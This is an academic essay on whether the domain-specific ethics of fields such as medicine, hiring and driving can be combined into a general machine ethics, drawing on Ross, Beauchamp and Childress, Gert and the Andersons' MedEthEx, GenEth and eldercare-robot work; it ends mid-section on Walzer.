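# Combining the ethics of different domains into a general machine ethics

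## Domain ethics and what it would mean to combine them

Machine ethics is the field that tries to make the behaviour of machines ethically acceptable, as opposed to the behaviour of the people who use them. For most of the field's history, researchers have worked on one kind of machine in one kind of job, such as an adviser for doctors, a reminder system for elderly patients, or a control system for a car. If a machine has two jobs, the rules for one may require a question that the rules for the other forbid. For example, a hospital might use the same AI assistant to give patients health information and to screen applicants for jobs at the hospital. The assistant should ask patients about illnesses and medication, because it cannot give safe advice otherwise. It should not ask job applicants about these, because an applicant's epilepsy or depression is, with few exceptions, none of the employer's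 business.

A nurse who sits on a hiring panel can switch between the ethics of nursing and the ethics of hiring without a new moral theory, because she also has moral sense that belongs to neither job. A machine that has only the two sets of rules has nothing else to guide it when a case falls under both sets, or neither.

### Domains and their ethics

A domain is a field of activity, such as medicine, driving or recruitment, with its own purposes, roles and typical moral problems. Its domain ethics consists of the duties, rules and priorities that people accept for conduct within it. Zuber, Kacianka and Gogoll (2022) use the term similarly in *Big data ethics, machine ethics or information ethics?*, tying each domain ethics to a part of society with its own purpose and moral problems. Their main example is medicine, whose guiding value is healing, and they rank all its other values below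 healing.

The purpose of medicine is healing, but that purpose probably doesn't settle every ethical question within it. In *How Machines Can Advance Ethics* (2009), Anderson and Anderson describe a patient who refuses an antibiotic because of long-standing religious beliefs, understanding the harm that may result. They report that medical ethicists would have the doctor accept his decision. Still, doctors at least have a shared purpose to argue from, which Zuber and colleagues point out that software engineers lack. Software engineers' products are used in every part of society, and they have neither a common professional history nor a licensing system to bind them to common values. So a machine that works in several domains cannot take its ethics from the profession that built it. Zuber and colleagues would combine an ethics of the digital product itself with the ethics of the domain where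 people use it, which works well enough as long as there is only one such domain.

A general machine ethics would guide a machine in any domain, including domains for which nobody has written rules. A machine with rules for a hundred domains would still lack a general ethics if it had no guidance outside them.

### Duties that can give way

Much of the work on writing down a domain's ethics for machines starts from a list of duties, none of them absolute. The idea comes from the Scottish philosopher W. D. Ross. In *The Right and the Good*, Ross (1930) imagines that he has promised to meet a friend for some trivial purpose but could prevent a serious accident by not turning up. He thinks he should break the promise. G. E. Moore, who held that the right act is whichever one produces the most good, would explain this by comparing the good on each side. Ross's explanation is that he has duties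 both to keep promises and to relieve distress, and that in these circumstances relieving distress is "more of a duty". The two views lead to different conclusions if keeping the promise and helping somebody to whom he has promised nothing would do exactly equal amounts of good. On Moore's view he would then have no reason to prefer either act, but Ross would not hesitate to keep the promise.

Ross calls such a duty a prima facie duty, meaning that it holds unless a stronger duty outweighs it in a particular case. He apologised for the phrase because "prima facie" suggests a first impression that may turn out to be false, whereas he meant something that really counts even when it is outweighed. He lists seven duties, without claiming the list is complete: fidelity (keeping promises and not lying), reparation for one's own wrongs, gratitude, justice, beneficence, self-improvement and non-maleficence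 (not injuring others). He thought non-maleficence more binding than beneficence, so that in general one may not kill one person to keep another alive. Apart from a few such remarks, he doesn't rank the duties. He says one must study the situation as fully as one can and then judge which duty weighs more, and that this judgment is only ever an opinion.

That is awkward for a machine, which has no such opinions to consult. Anderson and Anderson think it unsatisfactory for people too, because people's intuitions differ and tend to favour their own interests. They still adopted Ross's approach, partly because a designer can fit the list of duties to the domain, perhaps with one set for business and others for journalism, law or sport. The approach lacks a principle for deciding between conflicting duties, so they set out to have a computer learn one from cases on which ethicists agree.

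The best-known list for a single domain is the four principles of biomedical ethics from the bioethicists Tom Beauchamp and James Childress: respect for autonomy, nonmaleficence, beneficence and justice. *Empirical investigation of the ethical reasoning of physicians and molecular biologists* briefly describes respect for autonomy as both leaving people's autonomous actions free from control by others and helping people to choose by informing them and making sure that they understand. Nonmaleficence and beneficence are close to Ross's duties of the same names, but Ross does not list autonomy, and the medical list omits his duties of keeping promises, gratitude and self-improvement. Justice also means something different in the two lists. For Ross it concerns happiness in proportion to merit, which few people would want a hospital to use in allotting beds, whereas in medicine it mostly concerns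 a fair distribution of care and its burdens.

A list like this is useful only to some machines. In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009), the philosopher James Moor calls a machine an implicit ethical agent if its designers have built ethical considerations into it, as with a cash machine that must pay out the right sum. An explicit ethical agent can itself process ethical information about a variety of situations and find a reasonable resolution when principles conflict. A full ethical agent also has consciousness, intentionality and free will, as normal adult humans do. Moor concedes in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics* (2007) that the line between implicit and explicit agents may sometimes be only a matter of degree. Combining domain ethics is mainly a problem for explicit agents, because there is no need to reconcile the rules built into implicit agents such as a cash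 machine and an alarm that warns pilots they are too close to the ground.

### Four things that combining can mean

Combining the ethics of different domains could mean any of four things: putting all the rules together, keeping them separate under a rule that determines which applies, deriving them all from one theory, or extracting what they have in common. Whether they can be combined depends on which of these is meant.

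The crudest way to combine domain ethics is to put all the rules together. The hospital assistant would get a single list of rules and have to obey all of them at all times. This works only if the two sets of rules are compatible, meaning that an agent can always comply with both. The assistant's two sets are incompatible because one requires it to ask about illnesses and the other forbids it to.

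Compatible rules can also cause problems. *ContextAdapt* (Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, 2026) compares how professional codes treat honesty. Medical guidance expects full disclosure to the patient, except where the disclosure itself would seriously harm them. A lawyer owes candour to the court first, and has no equivalent duty to volunteer an uncomfortable truth to the client. A machine might satisfy both codes by volunteering uncomfortable truths to clients and patients alike, but this would impose a medical duty on legal practice, where the profession never adopted it. Whenever one code requires what another only permits, combining them in this way applies the stricter rule in every domain.

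The checking also gets harder with more domains. Ten domains make 45 pairs, and checking every pair can still miss conflicts among three or more rules. Suppose one rule requires the machine to inform either the patient or the family, a second forbids informing the patient, and a third forbids informing the family. The machine can obey any two of these rules but not all three.

Writing a scope into each rule, meaning the situations and agents to which it applies, removes the contradiction but leaves the ethics of the two domains mostly uncombined. For example, a machine could be required to ask about illnesses when giving health advice and forbidden to ask when screening applicants. It would then be back to two rulebooks and would have to know which job it is doing.

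That amounts to keeping the domain ethics apart under a selecting rule. In one sense this can always be done, since nobody has to rewrite the medical code or the hiring code, and the two never conflict so long as the rule picks exactly one. All the difficulty is then in writing the selecting rule. Suppose an applicant mentions during her screening that she has stopped taking her insulin. If the rule picks hiring, the assistant passes over the remark. If it picks health, the assistant starts asking an applicant about her diabetes. A decent human recruiter would probably pause the screening to make sure she was all right, and then keep what she said out of the hiring decision, which is more than either code provides for. This arrangement also cannot be a general machine ethics on its own, because in a domain without rules there is nothing to select. Some writers would accept that limit. Anderson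 and Anderson, for instance, would confine machines to activities on which there is moral consensus.

Deriving every domain's rules from one ethical theory looks more ambitious. If the theory is consistent, so are the rules that follow from it, and it also covers domains that nobody has thought about yet. A utilitarian can work out a policy for transplant waiting lists by asking where the organs would do the most good, which favours the young and the otherwise healthy. Zuber and colleagues use this example, but they add that always acting on utilitarian standards would not make anyone the best doctor, since the theory may leave out things like emotional support. So the derivation may not yield medical ethics as doctors accept it. A utilitarian can reply that medical ethics ought to change. That is a respectable position, but it replaces the domain ethics, and the aim was to combine them.

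It is also hard to choose which theory to use. Anderson and Anderson observe that no theory with a single principle is generally accepted, since act utilitarianism can justify sacrificing one person for a greater net good and critics accuse Kant's theory of ignoring consequences. Ross doubted that there had to be a single principle at all. When he asked why he was bound to do something, he found in one case that he had made a promise and in another that he had wronged somebody, and he could not reduce either reason to the other. He added that if further reflection found a perfect logical basis for his list of duties, so much the better. Nearly a century later, there is still no agreement. Anyone who has settled on a theory can carry out the derivation, but they will disagree with everyone who has settled on another one, and very likely with some of the domain rules too.

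A common core is the set of duties, along with any priorities among them, that several domain ethics share. Such a core always exists, though it may be empty, and adding a domain can shrink it but never enlarge it. How much it contains, and whether that is enough to decide cases, depends largely on how abstractly one describes the duties. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi traced honesty, autonomy and confidentiality through professional standards in medicine, law, finance and national security. The core looks substantial if one compares only these words, but it shrinks when one asks to whom the professional owes each duty. In medicine that is usually a person, while in national security it can be an institution, and what needs protecting can be classified information. All four professions could accept "be honest", but the hospital assistant could not work out from that phrase whether to hold back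 a piece of bad news. Beauchamp and Childress are more hopeful because, as *Toward a Global Bioethics* explains, they believe in a universal common morality that professions and cultures make more specific in their own ways.

Shared priorities would help a machine resolve conflicts more than shared words would. If every domain ranked not harming above helping, as Ross thought people in general do, a machine in an unfamiliar domain would have at least one way to settle a conflict. This makes the common core the most promising of the four as a start on a general machine ethics, because it begins with what the domains already accept and might still apply beyond them. Whether the domains share enough such priorities is an empirical question.

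### From single domains to general-purpose models

Machine ethics began with single domains for practical reasons. Moor noted in 2007 that computers worked best in well-defined domains and not very well in open environments, and he thought it very unlikely that robots would soon make competent ethical decisions over a wide range of situations. Anderson and Anderson chose medicine partly because ethicists agreed more there than in other areas, having discussed many pressing cases that doctors, nurses, insurers and hospital ethics boards needed answers to. A program that learns from ethicists' verdicts needs verdicts they agree on. Even *GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014), a tool for codifying principles in any given domain, took one type of dilemma at a time.

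This suited machines with one job, but a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text, responds to requests on almost any subject. Such models already guide doctors' diagnoses and lawyers' research, as *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) points out, and a single model can do both. Yet researchers have mostly checked whether the models' outputs align with human moral values. Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that the field has neglected whether the models can identify and correctly apply moral norms that vary with context, as the hospital assistant has to do.

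Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi have tested something close to this. They built 107 scenarios from professional standards in their four domains, put each one to 12 language models ten times, and had three models judge the answers without knowing which model had written them. The recommended actions scored an average of 95.9% for agreement with the professional standard. The models gave the relevant profession's reasons much less reliably, in 25.6% to 76.9% of cases depending on the model. These results call for some caution, because the three judges were also among the 12 models tested, and the reason a model states may not reflect how it reached its answer. Still, the gap is large. A model can recommend what a doctor should do without giving any reason specific to medicine. Perhaps it relies on a general principle that mostly agrees with the medical code, or perhaps it has absorbed the code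 and does not mention it. These two possibilities would lead to different recommendations in a domain where the general principle and the local code disagree, or where there is no code.

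## How a machine learns the ethics of one domain

Ross relied on judgment to settle conflicts between duties. Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, instead have a program search for a rule that agrees with ethicists' verdicts on particular cases. They first did this for one medical dilemma, then wrote a tool for doing it in any domain, and later had a robot choose its actions by a rule learned this way.

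*An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes an earlier, simpler program called Jeremy, which does Jeremy Bentham's utilitarian arithmetic. For each person an action affects, Jeremy multiplies the pleasure or displeasure (from 2 to −2) by its likelihood (0.8, 0.5 or 0.2). It adds up the results and recommends the action with the highest total. A machine can do this at least as well as a person, but the Andersons reject utilitarianism, so they kept only the idea of putting numbers on actions. In their later programs, the numbers measure how far an action satisfies or violates each of several duties.

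### The patient who refuses treatment

The medical program MedEthEx advises on a single type of dilemma. A competent adult patient has refused a treatment that a health professional recommended, and the professional must decide whether to try again to change the patient's mind or accept the decision as final.

Three of Beauchamp and Childress's four principles apply here: nonmaleficence, beneficence and respect for autonomy. Each of the two actions gets a score for each of these duties, from −2 for a serious violation to +2 for the fullest satisfaction. For nonmaleficence, +2 means the action will probably prevent severe harm, and −2 means it will probably lead to severe harm that was preventable. Beneficence is scored in the same way, but for improvements in the patient's quality of life. Autonomy has only three possible scores here: −1 for trying again, +1 for accepting a refusal that the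 professional thinks is not fully autonomous, and +2 for accepting a fully autonomous one. A refusal is fully autonomous if the patient understands his situation well enough and is sufficiently free of outside pressure and of things like pain, drug effects or irrational fears.

The program learned from four cases. In the first, the religious patient refuses a life-saving antibiotic. In the second, a patient with a virus that will run its course refuses a medicine that would only ease his symptoms, because he has heard a false rumour that it is unsafe. In the third, a patient with incurable cancer refuses chemotherapy that would give him a few more months, because he has convinced himself that he doesn't have cancer. In the fourth, a patient refuses safe, simple surgery on a large growth on his face that has damaged his career and social life, and his doctor thinks he is refusing because he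 is depressed.

The table gives the scores for nonmaleficence, beneficence and autonomy, in that order. The last column contains the duty differentials, which are the scores of the better action minus those of the worse one.

| Patient | Try again | Accept | Better action | Duty differentials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religious refusal of antibiotic | +2, +2, −1 | −2, −2, +2 | Accept | −4, −4, +3 |
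| False rumour about medicine | 0, +1, −1 | 0, −1, +1 | Accept | 0, −2, +2 |
| Denial of cancer | +1, +1, −1 | −1, −1, +1 | Try again | +2, +2, −2 |
| Depression and facial growth | 0, +2, −1 | 0, −2, +1 | Try again | 0, +4, −2 |

No sensible set of weights for the duties fits these verdicts, so the program cannot just multiply, add up and compare totals as Jeremy did. For the cancer patient, two units each of nonmaleficence and beneficence must outweigh two units of autonomy, so the weights of those two duties together must exceed the weight of autonomy. For the religious patient, three units of autonomy must outweigh four units of each of the others, so the weight of autonomy must be more than a third larger than the other two combined. These two conditions cannot both hold. The conflict depends on the scale, though. If accepting a fully autonomous refusal scored +10, some weights would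 fit.

Anderson and colleagues instead used inductive logic programming, a machine-learning technique that looks for logical rules that hold for every positive example and for no negative one. The positive examples were the four cases in the table, and the negative examples were the same cases with the two actions swapped. The result is a decision principle with four alternatives. One action is preferable to another if its duty differentials meet any of these conditions:

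- autonomy is at least +3;
- nonmaleficence is at least −1, beneficence at least −3 and autonomy at least −1;
- nonmaleficence is at least +1 and autonomy at least −2;
- beneficence is at least +3 and autonomy at least −2.

Under the learned rule, the professional should challenge a refusal that isn't fully autonomous if accepting it would lead to any harm or a serious loss of benefit. This rule is consistent with Ross's view that avoiding harm is more binding than doing good, although nobody programmed that priority in.

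The scales allow only 18 cases, because there are three levels of harm at stake, three of benefit and two of autonomy. Under the learned principle, the professional accepts all nine fully autonomous refusals. She also accepts two of the other nine, in which no harm and at most a modest benefit are at stake. In the remaining seven, she tries again to change the patient's mind. Learning the right answer to all 18 cases from four is a real success, but "right" here means agreement with the published views of two bioethicists, Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, and with the project's own ethicist, whose views the team took to reflect a general consensus.

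Much of the difficulty also comes before anyone applies the principle. Somebody has to decide whether the man with the growth on his face is depressed or has simply made up his mind, and that determines whether his refusal counts as fully autonomous. MedEthEx's interface turns the user's answers to a set of questions into scores, but the user still has to know the answers.

### Learning a driving principle step by step

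MedEthEx started with duties and scales that its designers had chosen. Anderson and Anderson wanted GenEth to start with no duties or scales, so that an ethicist could build them up in any domain by entering cases.

GenEth represents everything as whole numbers. An ethically relevant feature, such as harm or respect for autonomy, has a number for how far it is present or absent in an action. Each feature comes with a duty either to maximise or to minimise it. If the duty is to maximise, its score equals the feature's number, and if it is to minimise, the sign changes. An action is then a list (a "tuple") of duty scores, and a case is a tuple of duty differentials between two actions. A decision principle *p* has this form:

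*p*(*a*₁, *a*₂) is true if (Δ*d*₁ ≥ *v*₁₁ and … and Δ*d*ₙ ≥ *v*ₙ₁) or … or (Δ*d*₁ ≥ *v*₁ₘ and … and Δ*d*ₙ ≥ *v*ₙₘ).

Here Δ*d*₁ is how much more action *a*₁ satisfies the first duty than action *a*₂ does, and each *v* is a lower bound. If the differentials meet all the bounds in any one bracket, *a*₁ is preferable. The MedEthEx principle has the same form, with four brackets.

The Andersons' example is a car that can take control from its driver when the driver speeds, leaves the lane or is about to hit something. In their Case 1, an object is ahead and the driver has moved into another, clear lane. The ethicist names three features, all to be maximised: preventing collisions, staying in lane and respecting the driver's autonomy. Taking control scores (1, −1, −1) and leaving the driver in control scores (1, −1, 1). The ethicist prefers the second action, so the positive case is (1, −1, 1)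 minus (1, −1, −1), which is (0, 0, 2). Swapping the actions gives the negative case, (0, 0, −2).

Scores run from −1 to 1 so far, so differentials run from −2 to 2. GenEth starts with the lowest possible bounds, (−2, −2, −2). Every pair of actions meets these bounds, so every action counts as preferable to every other. GenEth then raises the bounds until the negative case no longer meets them. Raising the autonomy bound to −1 is enough, because the autonomy differential is −2 in the negative case and 2 in the positive case. The principle after Case 1 is therefore just Δautonomy ≥ −1.

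In Case 2, the driver has been drifting in and out of the lane with nothing ahead. Taking control scores (1, 1, −1), and leaving the driver in control scores (1, −1, 1). The ethicist prefers taking control, so the positive case is (0, 2, −2) and the negative case is (0, −2, 2). The principle from Case 1 gets both wrong because it depends only on autonomy.

Raising the bound on staying in lane to −1 excludes the new negative case and still covers Case 1. The drifting driver's positive case remains uncovered, though, and raising bounds can only exclude cases. GenEth therefore adds a second bracket, starting again from (−2, −2, −2). In this bracket the bound on staying in lane has to go up to 1, because at 0 it would still let in the negative version of Case 1, (0, 0, −2). The principle is now:

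(Δstaying in lane ≥ −1 and Δautonomy ≥ −1) or Δstaying in lane ≥ 1.

The principle covers both positive cases and neither negative one. GenEth stops there, so the principle stays as general as the cases allow and also applies to cases nobody has entered.

Four more cases add two more duties, keeping to the speed limit and preventing harm to people. A driver who speeds to get a passenger to hospital should keep control of the car, but the car should take over from one who speeds wildly for no apparent reason. The principle that GenEth learned from all six cases has five brackets. Under this principle, the car should prevent speeding unless the driver may be trying to save a life, which is sensible.

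Some of its other answers are not sensible. One of the five brackets contains only the condition that staying in lane is at least 1, with no bound on harm. Suppose a driver swerves out of the lane to avoid a child, and the car could take control and steer back. Taking control is better for staying in lane, so it counts as preferable. Leaving the driver in control is better for preventing harm, which is also sufficient by itself, so it counts as preferable too. The principle ranks each action above the other in a case that any human driver would find easy. None of the six cases set staying in lane against somebody's safety, so GenEth did not have to add a bound on harm to that bracket.

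Entering the case of the child would fix this. The Andersons call the principle's verdicts on untested cases provisional and expect more cases to refine the principle. GenEth can suggest what type of case to enter next, but the ethicist still has to come up with the case, and a great many cases could matter in driving.

### When identical cases get opposite verdicts

If two cases have the same features to the same degrees, GenEth does not allow an action to be right in one and the comparable action to be wrong in the other. If an ethicist's verdicts imply such a contradiction, either a verdict is mistaken or the description of the cases leaves out a difference between them. GenEth reports the contradiction and prompts the ethicist to change a verdict, add a feature or use a finer scale for the degrees.

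Anderson and Anderson illustrate this with a system that reminds patients to take their medication and must decide whether to notify an overseer, such as a doctor, when a patient won't take it. In one case, the medicine would make the patient slightly more comfortable but he doesn't want it just then, and the ethicist says not to notify. Notifying scores +1 for benefit and −1 for autonomy, and not notifying scores the reverse. In the next case, the medicine would make debilitating symptoms vanish, and the ethicist says to notify. This contradicts the first judgment, because both cases have the same scores on the existing scale. The ethicist resolves the contradiction by widening the scale for benefit to run from −2 to +2. The large benefit now gives a differential of 4 and the small one a differential of 2, so GenEth can place a bound of 3 between them.

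A finer scale doesn't help with a patient who doesn't respond. The medicine again offers only a small benefit, and the scores match those of the patient who declined, but this time the ethicist says to notify an overseer, who ought to know that the patient isn't responding. The missing feature is interaction, so the ethicist adds a duty to maximise it.

This is probably the most useful part of the method for combining domains, since the same check could be run on cases pooled from two of them. But a new feature can always separate two cases, so an ethicist who wants to keep both verdicts will never have to give one up. GenEth would accept either the patient's income or his silence as a feature. The check can show that the cases must differ in some way if both verdicts are correct, but a person has to judge whether the difference matters morally.

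More recent systems use language models for some of this work. In *Principles2Plan* (2025), the user supplies a planning problem and some high-level ethical principles, and a language model drafts rules and lists the positive or negative features each involves, such as dishonesty. The user then reviews and corrects the rules. Reviewing drafted rules is quicker than entering cases one at a time, but the user has to spot a bad rule by reading it. GenEth would detect a rule that conflicts with an agreed verdict.

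### Asking ethicists to check the answers

Anderson and Anderson tested GenEth's principles with an "Ethical Turing Test", adapted from Alan Turing's test of whether a machine can pass for a person in conversation. In their version, a machine passes if enough of the actions it selects in dilemmas match those an ethicist prefers.

Five ethicists answered 28 multiple-choice questions from four domains: reminding patients about medication, reconsidering treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. Of their 140 answers, 123 (about 88%) agreed with the system. A majority of the ethicists agreed with it on each question, and all five did on 17 of them.

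This result is less impressive than it looks, though Anderson and Anderson call it promising. About 60% of the questions came from the cases that GenEth had learned from, and it is bound to reproduce those verdicts. One of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed with the system every time. Without that person's answers, agreement falls to 95 out of 112, or about 85%. That is still far better than guessing between two actions, which would be right about half the time. But it rests on only four people's answers, the designers picked the questions, and nobody tried to find questions on which the principles would fail, such as one about the swerving driver and the child.

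The Andersons had chosen medicine for its consensus, but the ethicists disagreed most about reconsidering treatment, the dilemma MedEthEx had started with. The Andersons reply that this decision is too sensitive to leave to a machine anyway, and that the ethicists agreed more clearly in the other three domains. That agreement is reassuring about reminder systems, but the disagreement over treatment suggests that the consensus behind the original 18 answers was weaker than it seemed.

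They expect to do better next time by rewording the questions to emphasise the ethically relevant features more. This would probably raise the score, but an ethicist who reads a question that already emphasises the features in GenEth's description is less likely to notice that the description left something out.

### A robot that sorts its actions

An adviser like MedEthEx only has to compare two actions in a situation that a person has described. A robot has to work out the situation itself and then choose among all the actions it could take. The Andersons built a prototype on a Nao, a small humanoid robot. In *Toward ethical intelligent autonomous healthcare agents*, they say they believe it was the first robot to use an ethical principle to determine its actions.

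*Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent* (Liao, Anderson and Anderson, 2018) describes how a robot that cares for elderly people makes decisions. The robot reduces what it senses and what it has been told to ten yes-or-no facts, such as whether its battery is low, whether it is time for a medication reminder and whether the patient has refused the medication. It has six possible actions: charging its battery, reminding the patient, engaging a patient who has been still for too long, warning the patient that it will notify an overseer, notifying the overseer, and looking for something to do. A decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions, turns the ten facts into a score for each action on each of seven duties. The robot then uses a learned principle to rank the actions from most to least preferable and performs the top-ranked one.

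*Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems* (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, 2017) gives an example in which the robot's first priority is to remind the patient. Reminding scores +1 for honouring commitments, and the other five actions each score −1. Charging the battery scores two points higher than reminding on the duty to stay ready for work, and looking for something to do scores two points higher on doing good for the patient, but the principle puts the commitment ahead of both. Warning the patient scores −1 on respect for autonomy and notifying the overseer scores −2, so the robot has some reason to try gentler measures first.

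This goes beyond a list of prohibitions, since the robot has to weigh even charging its battery against everything else it could do for the patient. *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot* (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, 2018) reports running the system both in simulation and on a real robot. This shows that a machine can run on a principle of this kind, but whether its choices are good depends on the scores. The scores come from the decision tree, which the system builds from examples provided by the project's ethicist, who also developed the seven duties.

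Liao and colleagues say that the version of the robot they started from also could not explain its actions, because the links from perceptions to scores, and from cases to the principle, were only implicit in the program. Their paper adds a formal system of arguments to make those links explicit. This matters because one reason to prefer an explicit principle to, say, a neural network is that the machine can justify its actions by citing the principle and the cases behind it.

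### How far a learned principle reaches

Each of these principles applies to only one type of dilemma, and a domain contains many types. MedEthEx cannot advise a doctor who must choose which of two patients gets a bed, because the team left the principle of justice out of the first version. Later systems have been broader. *METHAD*, by Meier, Hein and colleagues, describes an algorithm that advises on a range of dilemmas in medical institutions, though all of them are still medical.

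The Andersons reused one principle, applying what MedEthEx had learned about refusals of treatment to reminding elderly patients about medication, with "notify the overseer" as the counterpart of "try again". When they later had GenEth learn a principle from reminder cases alone, that principle gave equivalent answers. This is some evidence that a principle can be carried from one dilemma to another. But the two dilemmas are closely related, since both concern patients who decline medical help and both involve the same three duties. Even so, the reused principle didn't work for patients who didn't respond, because it was learned from cases of refusal, in which the patient has always responded.

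The Ethical Turing Test covered four domains, but the Andersons did not use it to try one domain's principle on another's questions. They could hardly have done so with these numbers, because the medical rule that protects a fully autonomous refusal requires an autonomy differential of at least 3. In the driving cases that differential can't exceed 2, so the rule would never apply to a driver. Someone would first have to decide how a driver's autonomy compares with a patient's, and neither set of cases contains that information.

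## Why ethical rules differ from one domain to another

A doctor should let a competent patient refuse treatment even if he will die without it, but most people would accept a car that takes control from a competent driver to prevent a much smaller harm. One explanation is that the same duty to respect autonomy applies in both cases, and the verdicts differ because the driver may hurt somebody else. Another is that medicine has its own morality, which gives patients' choices a status that drivers' choices lack. A third, more radical explanation is that the weight of autonomy changes from case to case. If the first explanation is right, a machine could learn that one duty and apply it in other domains, but the third implies that there is no such duty to learn.

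### One morality applied to different facts

Beauchamp and Childress, whose four principles dominate medical ethics, think that every domain starts from a common morality, the norms that human communities already share. A profession also has a particular morality. *Common morality and medical ethics* quotes their statement that common morality has authority in all communities, whereas a particular morality has authority only for a specific group. In *Principlism, common morality and the normative independence of biomedical ethics*, Annoni (2026) notes that Beauchamp and Childress introduced common morality only in the fourth edition of their textbook, in 1994.

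A general norm becomes a domain rule through specification, which means adding detail so that the norm fits a particular kind of case. The philosopher Henry Richardson set out the method in 1990. The added details can cover who should act, towards whom, when, how or for what purpose. Following the detailed rule must still be a way of following the general norm, and every added detail must be relevant to that norm. "Respect autonomy" can become "ask adult patients for consent before surgery", but not "ask tall patients for consent before surgery", because height is irrelevant to autonomy. In *Specifying Specification*, Paulo (2016) calls this a highly acclaimed method for maintaining a stable connection between an ethical theory's foundations and its applications.

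The hospital assistant's two rules about illness can both come from a single norm against exposing people to easily avoidable harm. When the assistant gives health advice, the patient may act on it, and some medicines are dangerous in combination. To avoid that harm, the assistant should ask about illnesses and other medicines before recommending one. When it screens job applicants, asking about illness can itself cause avoidable harm. An applicant's epilepsy is irrelevant to most jobs, but the hospital may reject her for it once it knows. The assistant should therefore not ask about an illness unless the work makes it relevant.

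Knowing the norm behind the rules helps when neither rule quite fits, as with the applicant who has stopped taking her insulin. A machine could work out from the norm that it should stop to check that she is all right, and that telling the hiring panel would expose her to a second harm.

Such a norm is easy to find when one already knows both answers, though. An employer could start from the same norm and conclude that the assistant should ask every applicant about epilepsy, because a seizure at work might injure a colleague. Answering him requires facts about how often that happens and a view about how much risk colleagues should accept, and the norm contains neither. Beauchamp (2003) acknowledges this gap in *The Nature of Applied Ethics*. He thinks general principles need supplementing with things like paradigm cases, empirical data and organisational experience, and he doubts that applied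 ethics is best defined as applying general theories to particular problems.

### The charge that the principles are only headings

Bernard Gert, K. Danner Clouser and Charles Culver also believe in a common morality, but they think that Beauchamp and Childress have described it badly. Clouser and Gert coined the word "principlism" for this mistake in 1990. Annoni explains that, in their view, a genuine ethical principle summarises a theory, so somebody who is unsure what the principle of utility implies can work it out from utilitarianism. The three critics conclude that the four principles, which have no theory behind them, are only chapter headings for things worth considering and "provide a guide only when no guide is needed". The principle of justice, for instance, calls for fair distribution but includes no account of what is fair.

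If that is right, it matters more for machines than for doctors, because a doctor can work out from experience what "justice" requires in a particular case, but a program given only that word and a list of patients has no rule to apply.

The history of the principles suggests why they are so general. In the early 1970s, American researchers worked under a mixture of codes, laws and guidelines that sometimes conflicted. Congress set up a commission in 1974, which produced three broad principles for research on human subjects: respect for persons, beneficence and justice. Gert and his colleagues think the commission abstracted these from the existing guidelines, and that its members could agree on them because they were not a detailed account of morality, which would have made agreement impossible. The commission succeeded in combining several bodies of rules into one, partly by leaving out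 the content on which people disagreed.

Gert's own system begins with ten moral rules. Seven forbid killing, causing pain, disabling, depriving people of freedom, depriving them of pleasure, deceiving and cheating. The other three require people to keep their promises, obey the law and do their duty. Anyone who breaks a rule without an adequate reason is liable to punishment, so Gert includes only rules that people can obey impartially all the time. People are encouraged but not required to follow moral ideals, such as relieving pain, because nobody can relieve everyone's pain.

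Gert and his colleagues complain that the four principles blur this distinction. "Respect autonomy" covers both not deceiving patients, which is always possible for a doctor, and helping each of them deliberate, which could take unlimited time. Beauchamp and Childress reply that morality does require some help, and that even Gert accepts a duty to help a child who collapses in your arms. Annoni points out that this is the only such exception in Gert's system, and that it applies only when helping requires almost nothing of the helper and prevents death or severe harm. The exception may be narrow for people, but a machine that talks to thousands of people a day can often warn somebody of a serious danger with almost no effort, and the applicant without her insulin would probably qualify.

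When somebody has a reason to break a rule, Gert's procedure has two steps:

1. Describe the case using only morally relevant features that everyone could understand, without scientific or cultural ideas that only some people have.
2. Ask what would happen if everybody knew that people were allowed to break the rule in cases of that description.

Breaking the rule is strongly justified if all moral agents would favour allowing it, unjustified if none would, and controversial if they would disagree.

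Suppose a patient tells the hospital assistant about his epilepsy, and the assistant promises to keep it secret. He then applies to work at the hospital as a clerk. In Gert's terms, telling the hiring panel would break a promise of secrecy about a condition that sometimes makes a man lose consciousness, to keep him out of a job he could do safely. If everybody knew that this was allowed, people with such conditions would stop mentioning them and get worse advice, and it is hard to see who would favour that. If he applied to drive an ambulance instead, breaking the promise might prevent deaths, and impartial people could disagree about whether that was worth frightening other patients into silence. A machine using this procedure would get more guidance than it could from the word "confidentiality", because it would keep the clerk's secret and would have to refer the driver's case to a person.

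The ten rules are the same in every domain, so most of the differences between professions must come from the rule to do one's duty. This keeps the list of rules short, but the content of those duties has to come from elsewhere. Gert and his colleagues concede that health workers may have special duties to help people achieve their ends, which no general rule imposes. Annoni thinks this concession undermines their attempt to ground medical ethics in common morality, because nobody can deduce a doctor's special duties from the moral rules, even though the duties must not normally conflict with them. A machine with only the ten rules would have a kind of general ethics, mostly about what not to do, but someone would still have to specify a nurse's duties to her patients.

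Beauchamp and Childress accept much of the charge that their principles are only headings. According to an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they have generally tried to accommodate their critics, whereas Gert has preferred to stress the disagreement. They agree that the principles are only a classification scheme until somebody interprets and specifies them. But they add that nobody starts from the principles alone. Doctors also have moral intuitions, shared norms, laws and professional codes, and they adjust all of these to one another until they cohere, which philosophers call reflective equilibrium.

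Annoni replies that this explains where the content comes from but not why anyone should accept it. A doctor deciding whether to withhold bad news is also deciding what respect for autonomy means in a case where she has interests of her own. A whole profession can do the same. Annoni's example is the International Code of Medical Ethics, which the medical profession mostly drafted and approved itself. A company that decided what "respect for users" means for its own product would also have an interest in the answer.

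A further worry about explaining domain differences by specification is that an ingenious person can find some fact that connects almost any rule to almost any general norm, so deriving a rule that is already known proves little. Predicting a domain's rules from the norms and the facts before reading its code of ethics would be more convincing.

### Goods that carry their own standards

In *Spheres of Justice* (1983), the political philosopher Michael Walzer argued that no single standard of fairness covers everything people distribute, because the right standard depends on what a good means to the people who share it. In his view, medical care should go to those who need it, offices to those who merit them, and ordinary commodities to those who offer something in exchange. Injustice occurs when success in one sphere brings advantages in another where it is irrelevant, as when rich people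 buy political office.

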